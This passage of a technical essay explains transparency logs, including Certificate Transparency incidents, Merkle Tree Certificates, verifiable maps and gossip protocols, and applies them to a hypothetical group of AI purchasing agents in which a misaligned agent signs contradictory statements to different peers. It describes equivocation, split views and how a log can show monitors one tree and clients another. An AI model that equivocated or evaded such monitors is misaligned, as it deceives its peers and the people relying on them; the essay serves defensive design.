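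Static logs store the tree as ordinary files that web servers can cache, which makes them cheaper to run. Ristić puts the cost of one, Tuscolo, at about $10,000 a year. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, now runs only static logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

The timestamp from a static log also includes the entry's position. In an example from July 2026 that Let's Encrypt published, the position is 346,277,125. A dishonest operator could sign such a timestamp without adding the entry, but an auditor would know where to look. If a different entry occupies that position, the timestamp, the tree head and an inclusion proof for the other entry together show that the operator broke its promise.

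### Issuing a certificate by logging it

In a July 2026 draft standard, Benjamin and colleagues propose Merkle Tree Certificates, which make logging part of issuing a certificate. Today an authority signs a certificate and arranges for others to log it. Under the draft, the authority keeps its own log and issues a certificate by adding an entry. It then signs the new tree head, which certifies everything in the tree. Outside parties check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures. The finished certificate contains the usual information, these signatures and an inclusion proof, which gives the browser evidence that the entry is in the log instead of a promise that it will be added.

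The main motive is the size of signatures that resist quantum computers, which are much larger than those in use today. One of the smaller standard ones takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a current signature, so a certificate with one authority signature and two timestamps would carry 7,260 bytes of signatures. Inclusion proofs consist of hashes, which don't grow in this way. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a large authority that signs a tree head every two seconds would need proofs of 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, for each batch.

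Those certificates still need several signatures, but browsers that update regularly can work without the signatures. About once an hour, the browser's maker could check the signatures on the latest part of each authority's log and send the browser hashes covering that part. A certificate from that part then needs only an inclusion proof, which is about 736 bytes for the same authority. If certificates last seven days, the browser stores at most 338 hashes per authority, or about 11 kilobytes.

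Log entries are also smaller, since they contain no signatures and only hashes of the public keys. According to slides from transparency.dev, this shrinks them by a factor of 11 with today's cryptography and 100 with post-quantum keys and signatures.

Several organizations are preparing to use the design. Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to develop such an authority through the end of 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Cloudflare plans to issue these certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four of the programs that decide which authorities browsers and operating systems trust (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Apple has already set rules for them, including three required cosignatures and a seven-day validity period (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum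 PKI*).

### A log for agents' statements

Laurie and colleagues point out that their mechanism could log any kind of data, given some rule about what to accept. For the purchasing agents, an entry could contain four things:

- the sender, S;
- the sequence number, 7;
- a hash of the statement joined to a random string;
- S's signature on all of this.

The operator would accept only entries signed by a registered agent, to keep strangers from flooding the log. The hash keeps the firms' business private. Without the random string, a competitor could hash "supplier X approved" and "supplier X rejected" and see which one matched. S sends the statement and the random string directly to its four colleagues, who can recompute the hash.

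The agents should copy Merkle Tree Certificates and require proofs. S submits its entry, waits for the next tree head, and sends B the statement with an inclusion proof, so B doesn't have to ask the operator for one. B checks S's signature, the proof and the operator's signature on the tree head. It also asks for a consistency proof from the last tree head it saw to the new one. If any of these is missing or wrong, B ignores the statement. If the log updates every second or so, the extra delay would probably be small compared with the time a language model takes to write the message.

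These checks are not enough to prevent equivocation. After logging "approved" as entry 7, S can log "rejected" as entry 8 but reuse the sequence number 7. The log now has eight entries, and the inclusion proof for the new one consists of H7, H56 and H1234. C finds the proof correct and accepts "rejected". The proof contains H7, the hash of the entry for "approved", but C can't tell from a hash what the entry was. Under the 2012 definition, both statements are valid, so the guarantee fails.

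The log does make S easy to catch. Anyone who downloads entries 7 and 8 can see that S signed two different statements with the same number. If B reads new entries every few seconds, it will learn of the contradiction a few seconds after S logs "rejected", but it may already have placed its order. If nobody reads the log, B and C are no better off than without one.

### Making the second statement fail

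The simplest repair is to count a statement only if no earlier entry has the same sender and number. C has to read the log from the beginning, so it finds "approved" in entry 7 and refuses "rejected" in entry 8. Only one entry in an ordered list can come first, so B and C can no longer accept different versions. The operator can't hide entry 7 from C, because C recomputes the root from the entries it downloaded, and the result won't match the tree head if one is missing.

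Each agent has to read every entry once and remember which numbers each sender has used. This is easy for a small group. If five agents each log one entry a minute, and each entry is three kilobytes to leave room for a post-quantum signature, each agent has to download about 22 megabytes a day. With a million agents logging at the same rate, each would have to download more than four terabytes a day.

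Giving each sender its own log avoids this work. S's statement 7 must then be the seventh entry in S's log, and C rejects an inclusion proof for any other position. Each position in a tree holds only one entry, and consistency proofs ensure that the entry stays the same as the log grows. C can therefore rule out a second statement 7 without reading any other entry. Merkle Tree Certificates number certificates in a similar way, combining the log's number with the entry's position. However, somebody has to track a separate series of tree heads for each sender. Letting S run its own log, as certification authorities do under the draft, would also be unwise, because S could then equivocate by keeping two versions of it.

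Another solution is a verifiable map, which assigns one value to each combination of sender and number. Key-transparency systems, which let users of messaging services check each other's encryption keys, use such maps to look up a key by the user's name. For the purchasing agents, the operator hashes "S, 7" to get a string of, say, 256 bits. The bits give the path from the root of a tree to the place reserved for S's statement 7, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The tree has 2²⁵⁶ places, almost all of them empty. Empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the operator computes one hash for each height and stores only the branches that contain something.

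To look up statement 7, C asks for the value in that place and for the neighboring hashes on the way to the root. This works like an inclusion proof. If the map holds N statements, the operator usually has to send only about log₂ N of those hashes, since C can compute the hashes of empty branches itself. The same method can prove that a place is empty. Under any one root, the operator can't prove both "approved" and "rejected".

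The operator could still replace "approved" with "rejected" and sign a new root, so an auditor has to check each update. For each new statement, the operator gives the auditor the neighboring hashes along its path. The auditor uses them to compute the root twice, first with an empty place at the end of the path and then with the new value there. If the first result matches the old root and the second matches the new root, the update filled an empty place and changed nothing else. The operator also records the successive roots in an ordinary append-only log, so that agents and auditors can check that they are using the same series of roots.

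Key-transparency systems have a harder task because users sometimes replace their keys legitimately, and somebody has to distinguish these changes from malicious ones. A numbered statement should never change, so the auditor can reject every replacement.

| Rule | What C checks | Who must follow every entry | S's second statement 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any logged entry counts | One inclusion proof | Monitors, to expose S | Valid |
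| First entry wins | All entries so far | Every recipient | Invalid |
| Position in S's own log | One inclusion proof | Nobody | Invalid |
| Verifiable map | One lookup proof | Auditors | Invalid |

For five firms, reading the whole log is probably the best choice, because it takes few resources and needs no auditors. Separate logs or a map would suit a service with many groups. If the operator is honest, each of the last three rules gives the agents the same protection as the trusted chip, so C refuses "rejected" as soon as it has finished its checks. Together with signatures, this is enough for a group of five agents to tolerate two Byzantine members in an asynchronous network, but the agents now depend on the operator as well as on each other.

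### What the operator can still do

An operator can silence an agent by refusing to log its statements. Certificate Transparency has the same weakness, which Ristić calls an issuance bottleneck, because an authority that can't get enough timestamps can't issue certificates. He writes that this had not caused worldwide outages, although log operators constantly had trouble with databases, storage and failures. A signed receipt gives the agent some protection. If the promised entry is still missing after the deadline, the receipt and a later tree head are evidence against the operator. But the operator can refuse to sign a receipt, and the agent can't prove to the others that it asked for one.

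The operator may also add an entry to the tree but refuse to let anyone read it. Benjamin and colleagues discuss this case for certificates, where monitors can tell from the size of the tree that the entry exists. Browser makers can then refuse to trust whatever it contains, and can also require signatures from parties that keep complete copies of the log. In the purchasing agents' case, anyone who has to read the whole log can no longer rule out that the hidden entry is an earlier statement with the same number, so the safe response is to accept nothing more until the entry appears.

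Delay is harder to prove. The operator could keep showing C an old tree head while B sees new ones. Tree heads are dated, so if the operator has promised a new one every few seconds, C can stop acting when the latest one it has seen is a minute old. C still won't know whether the operator, the network or an attacker caused the delay.

The most serious threat is a split view, in which the operator shows different versions of the log to different readers. Suppose the operator works with S and keeps two trees that share the first six entries, but puts "approved" seventh in B's tree and "rejected" seventh in C's. It signs both tree heads. Every inclusion proof is correct, and each tree is consistent with the one of size 6 that B and C saw earlier. Reading the whole log doesn't help C, because its copy doesn't contain "approved". Separate logs and verifiable maps fail in the same way. Laurie and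 colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

The agents could accept a statement only if it came first in both of two logs run by unrelated companies. A split view would then work only if both operators took part, because an honest one would show B and C the same first entry. If S submitted "approved" first to one log and "rejected" first to the other, the agents would accept neither. But an outage at either company would stop the group.

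A split view also creates lasting evidence. Once the operator has signed both trees, it can never merge them, because no consistency proof can link a tree head from one branch with a later one from the other. If B and C compare their tree heads for size 7, they find the operator's signatures on two different roots, which proves the fraud to anyone. Until somebody compares the tree heads, B and C can check proofs for months and find nothing wrong.

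## When real logs became inconsistent, and who noticed

Operators of Certificate Transparency logs have signed conflicting tree heads, apparently by accident in every known case. Andrew Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a service that watches the logs for unauthorized certificates and checks that operators keep their promises. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, he counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which put an end to the log. Eleven involved certificates that operators added late or never added. Four involved conflicting tree heads, from one Izenpe log, one Venafi log and two TrustAsia logs.

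### Two histories under one key

Izenpe, a Spanish certification authority, ran a public log and a test log and signed both with the same key. Browsers identify a log by its public key, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, pointed out that an attacker could submit a certificate to the test log, which few people watched, and get a timestamp that Chrome would accept as coming from the public log. Edgecombe tried this himself. Nearly four days after the date on the timestamp, his certificate was entry 17,891 in the test log and was still missing from the public log.

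Ayer confirmed the finding within hours. Izenpe shut down the test log the same day and admitted that it should have used separate keys, but said that only one certificate from a trusted authority was affected. Chrome removed the public log on May 30, 2016. The affected certificate was named "www-test08032016", which looks like a date in March, so the problem was probably about two months old when Edgecombe reported it.

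On February 28, 2017, an Amazon storage outage stopped the backups of a log run by the security company Venafi, while the log kept growing. Amazon's automatic scaling then shut down the server. When a replacement started that evening, it loaded the last successful backup, almost five hours old, and signed a tree head for 90,161 entries. But Venafi had already signed one for 90,167 entries, and the two trees had only the first 90,157 in common. All the certificates eventually reached the correct tree, though some were in a different order.

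Venafi noticed within two minutes and stopped the server, but by then nine monitors had received the wrong tree head. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017; STH stands for signed tree head), published about an hour and forty minutes after the wrong tree head appeared, includes both tree heads and a consistency proof that failed. Kurt Roeckx, who also collected data from the logs, had saved the entries from the wrong branch. Two of Google's monitors missed the wrong tree head because they checked the log just before and just after those two minutes.

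Two weeks later, another replacement server couldn't find its backup, started with an empty database and signed a tree head of size zero. The timestamp revealed the error, because Venafi had signed a tree head for 91,945 entries two hours earlier. A consistency proof would not have revealed it, since any list extends an empty one.

TrustAsia, a Chinese certification authority, cloned its production system to run stress tests meant to make its logs more reliable, then connected a test machine to the production system by mistake. On November 4, 2020, its Trust Asia 2021 log produced a conflicting tree head for 228,935 entries, a size the log had passed two weeks before. Ayer reported the conflict less than three hours later in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (2020). He had computed the correct root for that size from the entries he had downloaded, so he could show that the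 log's root was wrong. Roeckx's collection contained a correct tree head for 454,600 entries, signed a third of a second after the wrong one.

TrustAsia's own alarms had reported an overloaded database, and the company had to ask Ayer how he had found the inconsistency. Its investigation concluded that the mistake had also affected its 2020 log, and Chrome retired both logs. However, TrustAsia said the test machine was connected at about 21:40 China time, more than an hour after the wrong tree head's timestamp of 20:21. This may be a mistake in the report, and nothing suggests that TrustAsia acted in bad faith. But the public discussion ended without resolving the discrepancy, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to check an operator's explanation.

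### One history that no longer adds up

A log can also fail while showing everyone the same tree. In June 2021 a single bit flipped in the hash of entry 65,562,066 in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and DigiCert signed a tree head that included the damaged hash. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Cert Spotter caught this. It downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root, which didn't match the tree head, so it raised an alert at 01:02 UTC on June 30. Ayer reported the alert that morning, and Google's monitoring had also found the problem. After DigiCert said that a bit had shifted, Ayer tried flipping each bit of the correct hash until he found the version that was in the tree.

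DigiCert couldn't repair the log. To keep the damaged hash, it would have had to find a different entry with that hash, which is infeasible. To correct the hash, it would have had to sign a second root for a tree size it had already signed. Another log, Nimbus 2018, had a correct tree but returned entries that didn't match its tree heads. Its operator could fix that by returning the right entries, as Ayer noted at the time.

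*Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced that Chrome would retire the log on July 21 because of a flipped bit. There was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, and O'Brien said that a hardware fault or a cosmic ray could cause such an error. Another flipped bit ended DigiCert's Nessie 2024 log in May 2023.

Software bugs can do the same kind of damage. The Swiss company IPng Networks started its Halloumi logs on August 24, 2025, using an early release of the program TesseraCT. In *Introducing TesseraCT static logs*, van Pelt (2025) promised extra caution because the company thought it might be the first to run that version. A bug then put incorrect data into two entries of Halloumi 2026h2, the part of the log for certificates that expire in the second half of 2026. According to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* (2025), the company retired that part on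 September 8 and started a replacement. So somebody must have found the fault within 15 days of the launch. The damage was small because browsers didn't yet accept the log.

### What monitors catch, and what they would miss

A few people did most of this work. Ayer was the first to publicly report the conflicts at Venafi and TrustAsia, and Roeckx provided further evidence both times. Chrome now has its own monitor, which checks that trees are consistent. Chrome's engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours, according to slides from transparency.dev. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy also tells operators to look for faults in their own logs.

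Monitors found the conflicting tree heads at Venafi and TrustAsia within hours, but other faults took longer to find. *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023* (Thompson, 2023) reports that Chrome's auditing and Cloudflare's monitoring discovered on August 6, 2023 that DigiCert's Nessie 2023 log had failed to add certificates it had accepted on August 1. In March 2022, *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022) reported that a log had been returning a few entries with incorrect timestamps because of a database migration the previous December.

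A fault could also go unnoticed because nobody requests the affected entries. In spring 2026, a monitor's operator reported that Sectigo's Elephant 2026h1 log was returning errors for some entries, and Sectigo traced them to a corrupted index. Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, at first suspected an outage that had ended about six days before the first error. Nobody had requested those entries since the outage, so the damage could have dated from then. But the rebuilt index also became corrupted, and he began to suspect the underlying system, such as its memory or disk controller. The errors stopped after Sectigo moved the log to a different host, and Sectigo didn't have to retire it.

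Monitors caught the wrong tree heads because the operators' servers gave them to anyone who asked at the right moment. Venafi's wrong tree head reached nine monitors in two minutes but missed both of Google's. If Venafi had meant to deceive one bank's customers, it could have shown a false tree only to those customers and given every monitor the correct one. The monitors would have found nothing wrong, however often they checked. Venafi might not even have needed to show the customers a tree, because browsers accept timestamps without inclusion proofs.

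So the absence of deliberate split views from the public record is weak evidence that they don't happen. The record shows that monitors quickly catch conflicts that operators don't try to hide, but we can't infer from it how many targeted attacks have taken place or how long one would last.

### Why an accident counts as misbehavior

After the Venafi incident, Ben Laurie of Google, a co-author of the Certificate Transparency standard, argued for keeping the log. Every certificate Venafi had promised to log was now in it, so he thought Venafi had met the system's intent, if not its exact rules. He said that no operator can be perfectly reliable and that disqualifying a log is very disruptive. He suggested that monitors could add an exception for the one bad tree head once someone had manually checked that it was harmless.

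Ayer replied that Venafi's actions were "indistinguishable from those of a malicious log". A dishonest operator could show Google a complete tree, show other monitors one without the fraudulent certificates, and blame a technical problem if caught. He had made the same point about Izenpe the year before, when he argued that Certificate Transparency would be worthless if an operator could explain away a conflicting tree head by saying it came from a different log.

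Cert Spotter had followed the wrong branch, so more than a thousand later certificates didn't produce the root it expected, and it rejected them. To recover, a monitor would have to go back to a point before the split, but some versions of Cert Spotter didn't keep old tree heads. Monitors that didn't check roots were missing certificates without detecting it. Since monitors pass tree heads on to each other, the bad tree head could keep setting off alarms for years.

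Ryan Sleevi, who spoke for Chrome in the discussion, was also concerned that Venafi might have issued a timestamp during the confusion for a certificate that it never added to the correct tree. Outsiders would have no way to know. Laurie answered that any operator can do this at any time, which seems right. But his case for leniency still depended on evidence from Venafi, such as its statement that it had issued no timestamps during the incident, and a public log is supposed to remove the need to trust the operator about such things.

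Chrome disqualified the log, even though Sleevi praised Venafi for an unusually detailed account of the accident. Honesty didn't save TrustAsia's log either, but Chrome invited the company to apply again with a new one.

Browsers can be this strict because they don't depend on any single log. Ayer explains that only one of the logs that had timestamped a certificate still had to be in good standing when the browser checked. The others could have failed after issuing their timestamps, as long as browsers accepted them at the time. Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, and none of those failures affected people browsing the web. If every certificate had depended on one log, retiring that log would have broken websites, and Laurie's argument would have been much stronger.

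### An agent restored from backup

The five purchasing agents could have the same problem as Venafi, even if S is honest. Suppose S signs "supplier X approved" as statement 7 and sends it to B, and then its server fails. S's owner restores it from a backup made between statements 6 and 7, so S has no record of statement 7 and evaluates X again. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and this time S rejects X. It signs "supplier X rejected" as statement 7 and sends it to C.

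B and C now have the same evidence against S that they would have if S had tried to deceive them. If they accept a bad backup as an excuse, a misaligned S can use that excuse too, and its owner could restore a real backup to support it. The group should therefore stop accepting S's key, whatever the cause. S's owner can apply to rejoin with a new key, as log operators do. S counts as one of the two faults the group can withstand, even though it is only broken.

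The group can be more forgiving if its mechanism makes the second statement invalid. For example, if S has its own log and "approved" is already the seventh entry, C refuses "rejected" in that position. Nobody has acted on a contradiction, so the group could let S stay without deciding whether S was honest.

S's owner can also prevent the accident. Before S sends a statement, ordinary code should save the statement's number and exact signed text where restoring a backup won't overwrite them. After a crash, S can then send the same text again instead of generating a new answer with the model. If the record might be incomplete, the owner should give S a new key before S signs anything else.

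Copies of an agent are just as dangerous as old backups. If the owner runs a second copy of S with the same key, for testing or to handle more work, each copy may sign its own statement 7. Something similar went wrong at Izenpe and TrustAsia. Sunlight, the static-log software described earlier, has a lock that detects reused keys and guards against more than one server writing to the same log. Ayer recommends that all log software have a similar safeguard, and agents that sign numbered statements need one too.

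Accidents may also affect several agents at once. The protocols for five agents assume that no more than two are faulty, but if three of the firms use the same cloud provider, one outage could lead all three to restore old backups on the same day. The group would then have three Byzantine agents, one more than the protocols allow for, even though none was misaligned.

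## Gossip: readers comparing what they were shown

A split view passes every check that B and C can make alone, but they can discover it by exchanging the tree heads they have received. This is called gossip. It exposes equivocation after it has happened, and how soon depends on how often readers compare tree heads, whom they ask and whether their messages get through.

### Histories that can never rejoin

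David Mazières and Dennis Shasha studied the same problem for file servers in *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (2002). Clients that communicate only through a server can't stop it from dividing them into groups that see different histories of the same files, but they can force it to keep those groups apart forever. Mazières and Shasha named this guarantee fork consistency, and in 2004 they and two colleagues described SUNDR, a network file system that provides it.

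With every operation in SUNDR, a client signs a list of the latest operation number it has seen from each client. Suppose B has made seven changes and C four, and the server hides C's fifth change from B. C's signed list for that change is (B 7, C 5). When B makes its eighth change, it signs (B 8, C 4). If the server is honest, one of any two lists is at least as high as the other in every position. These two lists are each ahead in one position, so any client that sees both knows that the server has forked the history. From then on, the server has to hide all of B's new changes from C and all of C's from B, and a single message between them that bypasses the server reveals the fork.

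SUNDR's designers also suggested a trusted machine that changes one file every few seconds. If B and C both see its latest change, the server can't have separated them for more than a few seconds.

Readers of a log can compare tree heads in the same way. Two signed tree heads of the same size with different roots prove equivocation, but the evidence is weaker if the sizes differ. Suppose an equivocating operator gives B a tree head covering seven entries and C one covering eight. An honest log's root also changes as the log grows, so the two tree heads don't obviously contradict each other. B and C can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce, but it can pretend to be offline. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues observed in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) that this leaves no tangible evidence, so everyone who hears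 the complaint has to test the log independently.

The purchasing agents can do better if they keep all the entries. C publishes four hashes, which cover entries 1 to 4, entries 5 and 6, entry 7, and entry 8. All four together produce the root the operator signed for size 8, and the first three produce a root for size 7. That root differs from the one in B's tree head, so anyone can verify that the operator signed two histories.

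### Agents that audit each other

PeerReview (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) has no log operator. Each participant keeps a log of its own messages, and other participants audit it, which makes PeerReview the closest model for a group of agents.

S's log is a chain of hashes. Whenever S sends or receives a message, it adds an entry e_k and computes

h_k = H(h_(k−1) ‖ e_k),

so each hash covers all the earlier entries. S has to attach its signature on k and h_k to every message it sends, and B ignores any message without one. B returns a signed acknowledgment, which commits B to having received the message. It also forwards S's signed hash to the participants responsible for auditing S. The PeerReview paper's term for them is witnesses, but they audit S's conduct and don't cosign tree heads.

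Suppose entry 12 in S's log records that it sent "approved" to B. If S signs a second chain for C, in which entry 12 records "rejected", the auditors will hold two different signed hashes for entry 12, which prove that S kept two logs. If S instead records both messages in one log, as entries 12 and 13, an auditor that reads the log will find two versions of statement 7.

S may also refuse to hand over its log. The auditors then send their request through other participants, which treat S as suspected until it answers. An honest agent on a slow connection may be suspected for a while, but it can clear itself by answering. Exposure is permanent and requires evidence that anyone can check, so nobody can expose an honest agent.

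PeerReview's auditors also replay the log on a reference copy of the participant's software. For language models, this replay has the same drawback as the one in Clement and colleagues' conversion, but comparing two copies of a numbered statement requires no model.

Some auditors may be misaligned too. With f = 2, a misaligned S has at most one accomplice, so assigning two auditors to S ensures that at least one is honest. That auditor can act only once it has both of S's signed hashes. If B and C forward them immediately, it will have proof shortly after the second message arrives. If they forward them only once an hour, B may place its order and C may commit its budget before the auditor has proof.

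### Tree heads carried by websites and routers

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to exchange tree heads, but left the method to a later document. Chuat and colleagues proposed passing them through websites. A browser adds its latest tree head to an ordinary encrypted request, and the website replies with one it received from an earlier visitor. Each needs to keep only the largest tree head it has seen. Once a consistency proof has shown that the larger tree extends a smaller one, any history that conflicts with the smaller tree also conflicts with the larger one.

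One simulation covered a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with about 2.5 million browsers taking part and a new tree head every two hours. When browsers and websites exchanged only tree heads, they had to ask the log for a consistency proof whenever the tree sizes differed, which added 8.58 log connections for every 100 web connections. When they also exchanged the proofs, this fell to 0.0058 per 100, or about one for every 17,000 web connections.

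At the end of a typical two-hour period, about 70% of browsers using the second method had a tree head from the last 24 hours. When google.com was the only website passing messages on, the share was 64%. One busy website can therefore provide nearly the same coverage, although browsers then have to trust it not to discard messages. The simulation measured how tree heads spread and didn't test how long a real attack would last.

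*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes several routes for gossip proposed in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Browsers could leave tree heads with websites for monitors to collect, return certificate timestamps in the same way, or report directly to a trusted auditor. According to Educated Guesswork, the draft was complicated and the IETF eventually abandoned it.

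In *Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency*, Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018) proposed that network equipment do the comparing. A router copies the tree heads that pass through it and asks the log to prove they are consistent. It sends these requests through an anonymity network such as Tor, so that the log's operator can't tell which routers are checking and avoid them. Their prototype kept up with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

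To estimate the coverage, Dahlberg and colleagues traced routes from about 3,500 networks to two log servers. If the 32 highest-ranked networks took part, they would cover 31.6% of clients contacting Google's server and 58.1% of those contacting one in the Nordic countries. Google's figure was lower because its servers are all over the world, so traffic reaches them through fewer networks. Routes changed little over the measurement period, so a client without protection would probably remain unprotected. Another weakness is that routers can read tree heads only if logs send them unencrypted. Dahlberg and colleagues relied on a Google service that sent tree heads over DNS, the internet's address lookup system, but Chrome seems to have dropped its plan to use DNS for checking logs.

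*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) uses a small set of known intermediaries, which could be the operators of other logs. A log sends each new tree head to all of them, and they check that it extends the last one they saw. A client then asks the intermediaries for recent tree heads and accepts one only if enough of them have signed it. In a simulation with a delay of 100 milliseconds between any two machines, the log needed 480 milliseconds to get a tree head accepted in the setting modeled on Certificate Transparency, and the client needed about 200 milliseconds to collect the answers. Intermediaries are sometimes offline and miss a tree head, so to find one with enough signatures for 90% of logs, clients had to request the last ten from each, which took about 44 kilobytes. The client waits for the signatures before it relies on a tree head, so this design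 goes further than comparing tree heads afterwards.

### What browsers do instead

No browser is known to have adopted gossip. Educated Guesswork explains that browsers don't normally communicate with each other, so they have no obvious way to find and contact each other. Treitz adds that home routers and firewalls often make users' machines hard to reach. Meiklejohn and colleagues attribute the lack of adoption to earlier designs requiring large changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication among many parties, or blockchains. Browsers also accept timestamps without fetching tree heads, so they have nothing to compare.

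These obstacles matter much less for AI agents that already exchange messages. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple's iMessage clients gossip about the log of users' encryption keys, which is easier because they already talk to each other. The purchasing agents could likewise attach their latest tree head to every message they send. B and C would then discover a split view the next time either wrote to the other about anything. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' design, a tree head takes 112 bytes, including a 64-byte signature. With a post-quantum signature, it would take about 2.5 kilobytes.

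Instead of gossip, Chrome relies on the sampled timestamp checks described earlier. Stark and Thompson (2020) noted in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* that Chrome verified the signatures on timestamps but not whether the logs had included the certificates as promised. In *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, DeBlasio (2023) describes Chrome's three current modes. Users who choose enhanced Safe Browsing, a security setting, send Google a sample of certificates and timestamps. For users on the default setting, Chrome does the partly anonymous lookup and sends a report only if it fails. Chrome does neither for users who have turned Safe Browsing off.

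In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, Lehmkuhl (2024) asked Google's engineers how often these checks happen. Chris Thompson replied that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000, and that Google expects most users to make few checks or none. A user with default settings can never send more than three reports. Even so, the checks had caught real failures, most recently at the Sabre 2025h1 log, which had missed its deadline for adding certificates.

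Treitz gives the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a client audits a certificate and n is the number of times clients receive a rogue one. If an attacker uses a rogue certificate on 100 connections, Chrome has about a 1% chance of catching it at its sampling rate. Reaching a 50% chance takes around 6,900 connections. An attacker that controls the victim's network can also block the report to Google. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome acknowledged in his reply to Lehmkuhl that the system "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack", though he said it works well for finding unintended faults.

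More frequent checks would reduce users' privacy. Lehmkuhl calculated that the lookup hides a user's website among only about two likely candidates, because people mostly visit popular sites. DeBlasio accepted the point and said it would prevent Chrome from raising the sampling rate under the current design. The purchasing agents don't have this problem, because S is supposed to give them all the same statement and they can compare it openly.

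Unlike gossip about tree heads, Chrome's method can reveal whether the certification authority was at fault, as well as the log. Treitz used automated proofs to study who can be held responsible when a browser accepts a false certificate. If browsers send tree heads to an honest monitor, the monitor can identify a log that equivocates. But it never receives the certificate, so it can't tell whether the authority did anything wrong. A dishonest log could also make a genuine certificate look suspicious by hiding it. If browsers send the certificate and its timestamps, as in Chrome's method, the monitor can identify both the authority and the log, provided it knows which certificates are genuine.

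For B and C too, two conflicting tree heads prove that the operator cheated, but not that S helped. To prove that S helped, they also have to exchange the two entries that S signed.

### The odds of catching a false log

In a large population, an agent can't compare tree heads with everyone. Suppose the operator shows a false log to one victim, which asks k randomly chosen peers for their tree heads. A fraction b of the peers are misaligned and repeat the false one, while the others report the true one. The victim misses the fraud only if all k peers are misaligned, which has probability

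bᵏ.

With b = 0.3 and k = 3, the victim's own queries miss the fraud 2.7% of the time. With twelve peers, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million.

| Share of peers repeating the false tree head | 1 peer asked | 3 peers | 5 peers | 10 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.24% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 65% | 27% | 12% | 1.3% |

The victim may also learn of the fraud when another agent contacts it. If every agent asks three random peers, an average of 2.1 honest agents will ask the victim. The chance that none does is about e^(−2.1), or 12%, so the chance that both routes fail is about 0.3%.

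These figures hold only if the attacker can't influence which peers the victim picks and honest peers always answer. If the operator supplies the list of peers, or can register thousands of fake agents, b may be close to 1. If each honest peer answers only 80% of the time, one query misses the fraud with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, and three queries all miss it with probability 0.44³ ≈ 0.085.

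Honest peers may have seen the false log too. Suppose 30% of peers are misaligned and the operator shows the false log to half of the honest ones. Those honest peers repeat the false tree head in good faith, so 65% of peers now give the false answer, and a victim who asks three peers misses the fraud 27% of the time. But there are now many victims, and any of them may discover it. If ten victims each ask three peers independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 400,000. An attacker who wants to avoid detection should therefore deceive as few readers as possible.

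The calculation fails completely if the attacker cuts the victim off. None of its queries reach an honest peer, so it misses the fraud with certainty, whatever the value of k. If the attacker can cut off a fraction c of its victims, the overall chance of a miss is

c + (1 − c)bᵏ,

which is never less than c. When c is 5%, asking three peers leaves a 7.6% chance of missing the fraud, and asking a hundred still leaves 5%. Dahlberg and colleagues regard isolated clients as beyond the reach of any gossip that works after the fact.

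Signed answers can at least make isolation noticeable. The victim sends each peer a new random number, and the peer signs it together with its tree head. The attacker can then block an honest peer's answer but can't forge it or reuse an old one. If too few answers arrive, the victim stops acting on the log, so the attacker can still halt the victim's work by blocking answers.

With only five agents, sampling makes little sense, so C should ask all four colleagues. If C asks only three, at least one will be honest, but the operator may have shown that agent the same false log it showed C. If B is the only agent with the other version, C has to hear from B. Requiring C to wait for all four answers would protect it, but would also let S or E block every decision by staying silent.

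Misaligned peers can also learn from a reader's requests. Treitz points out that a log may recognize monitors because they download every entry, whereas an ordinary client requests one proof. The log can then show monitors one tree and clients another. Treitz suggests that monitors imitate clients by requesting proofs of entries they already know. Agents could do the same by sending audit requests through the software they use for everyday lookups.

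### Monitors that compare before anyone relies on the log

Comparison can prevent equivocation if readers refuse to use a tree head until the comparison is complete. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for website certificates. Monitors check every log at regular intervals and jointly sign the tree heads that pass. Any number of certification authorities, logs and websites may be corrupt, as long as no more than f monitors are corrupt.

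Each monitor holds a share of a signing key, and any f + 1 of them can produce a threshold signature that a browser checks with a single public key. Since at most f monitors are corrupt, at least one honest monitor must have contributed to each signature.

The protocol, periodic consistent broadcast, handles each log as follows:

1. At the end of each period, the log's operator builds a new tree from that period's certificates. It signs the tree head and sends it to all the monitors with the certificates.
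2. Each monitor forwards the first valid tree head it receives, then waits for a fixed time in case a conflicting one arrives.
3. If none arrives and the certificates match the root, the monitor signs with its share of the key and sends the result to the others.
4. Once a monitor has f + 1 such contributions, it combines them into the joint signature and makes the signed tree head available to browsers.

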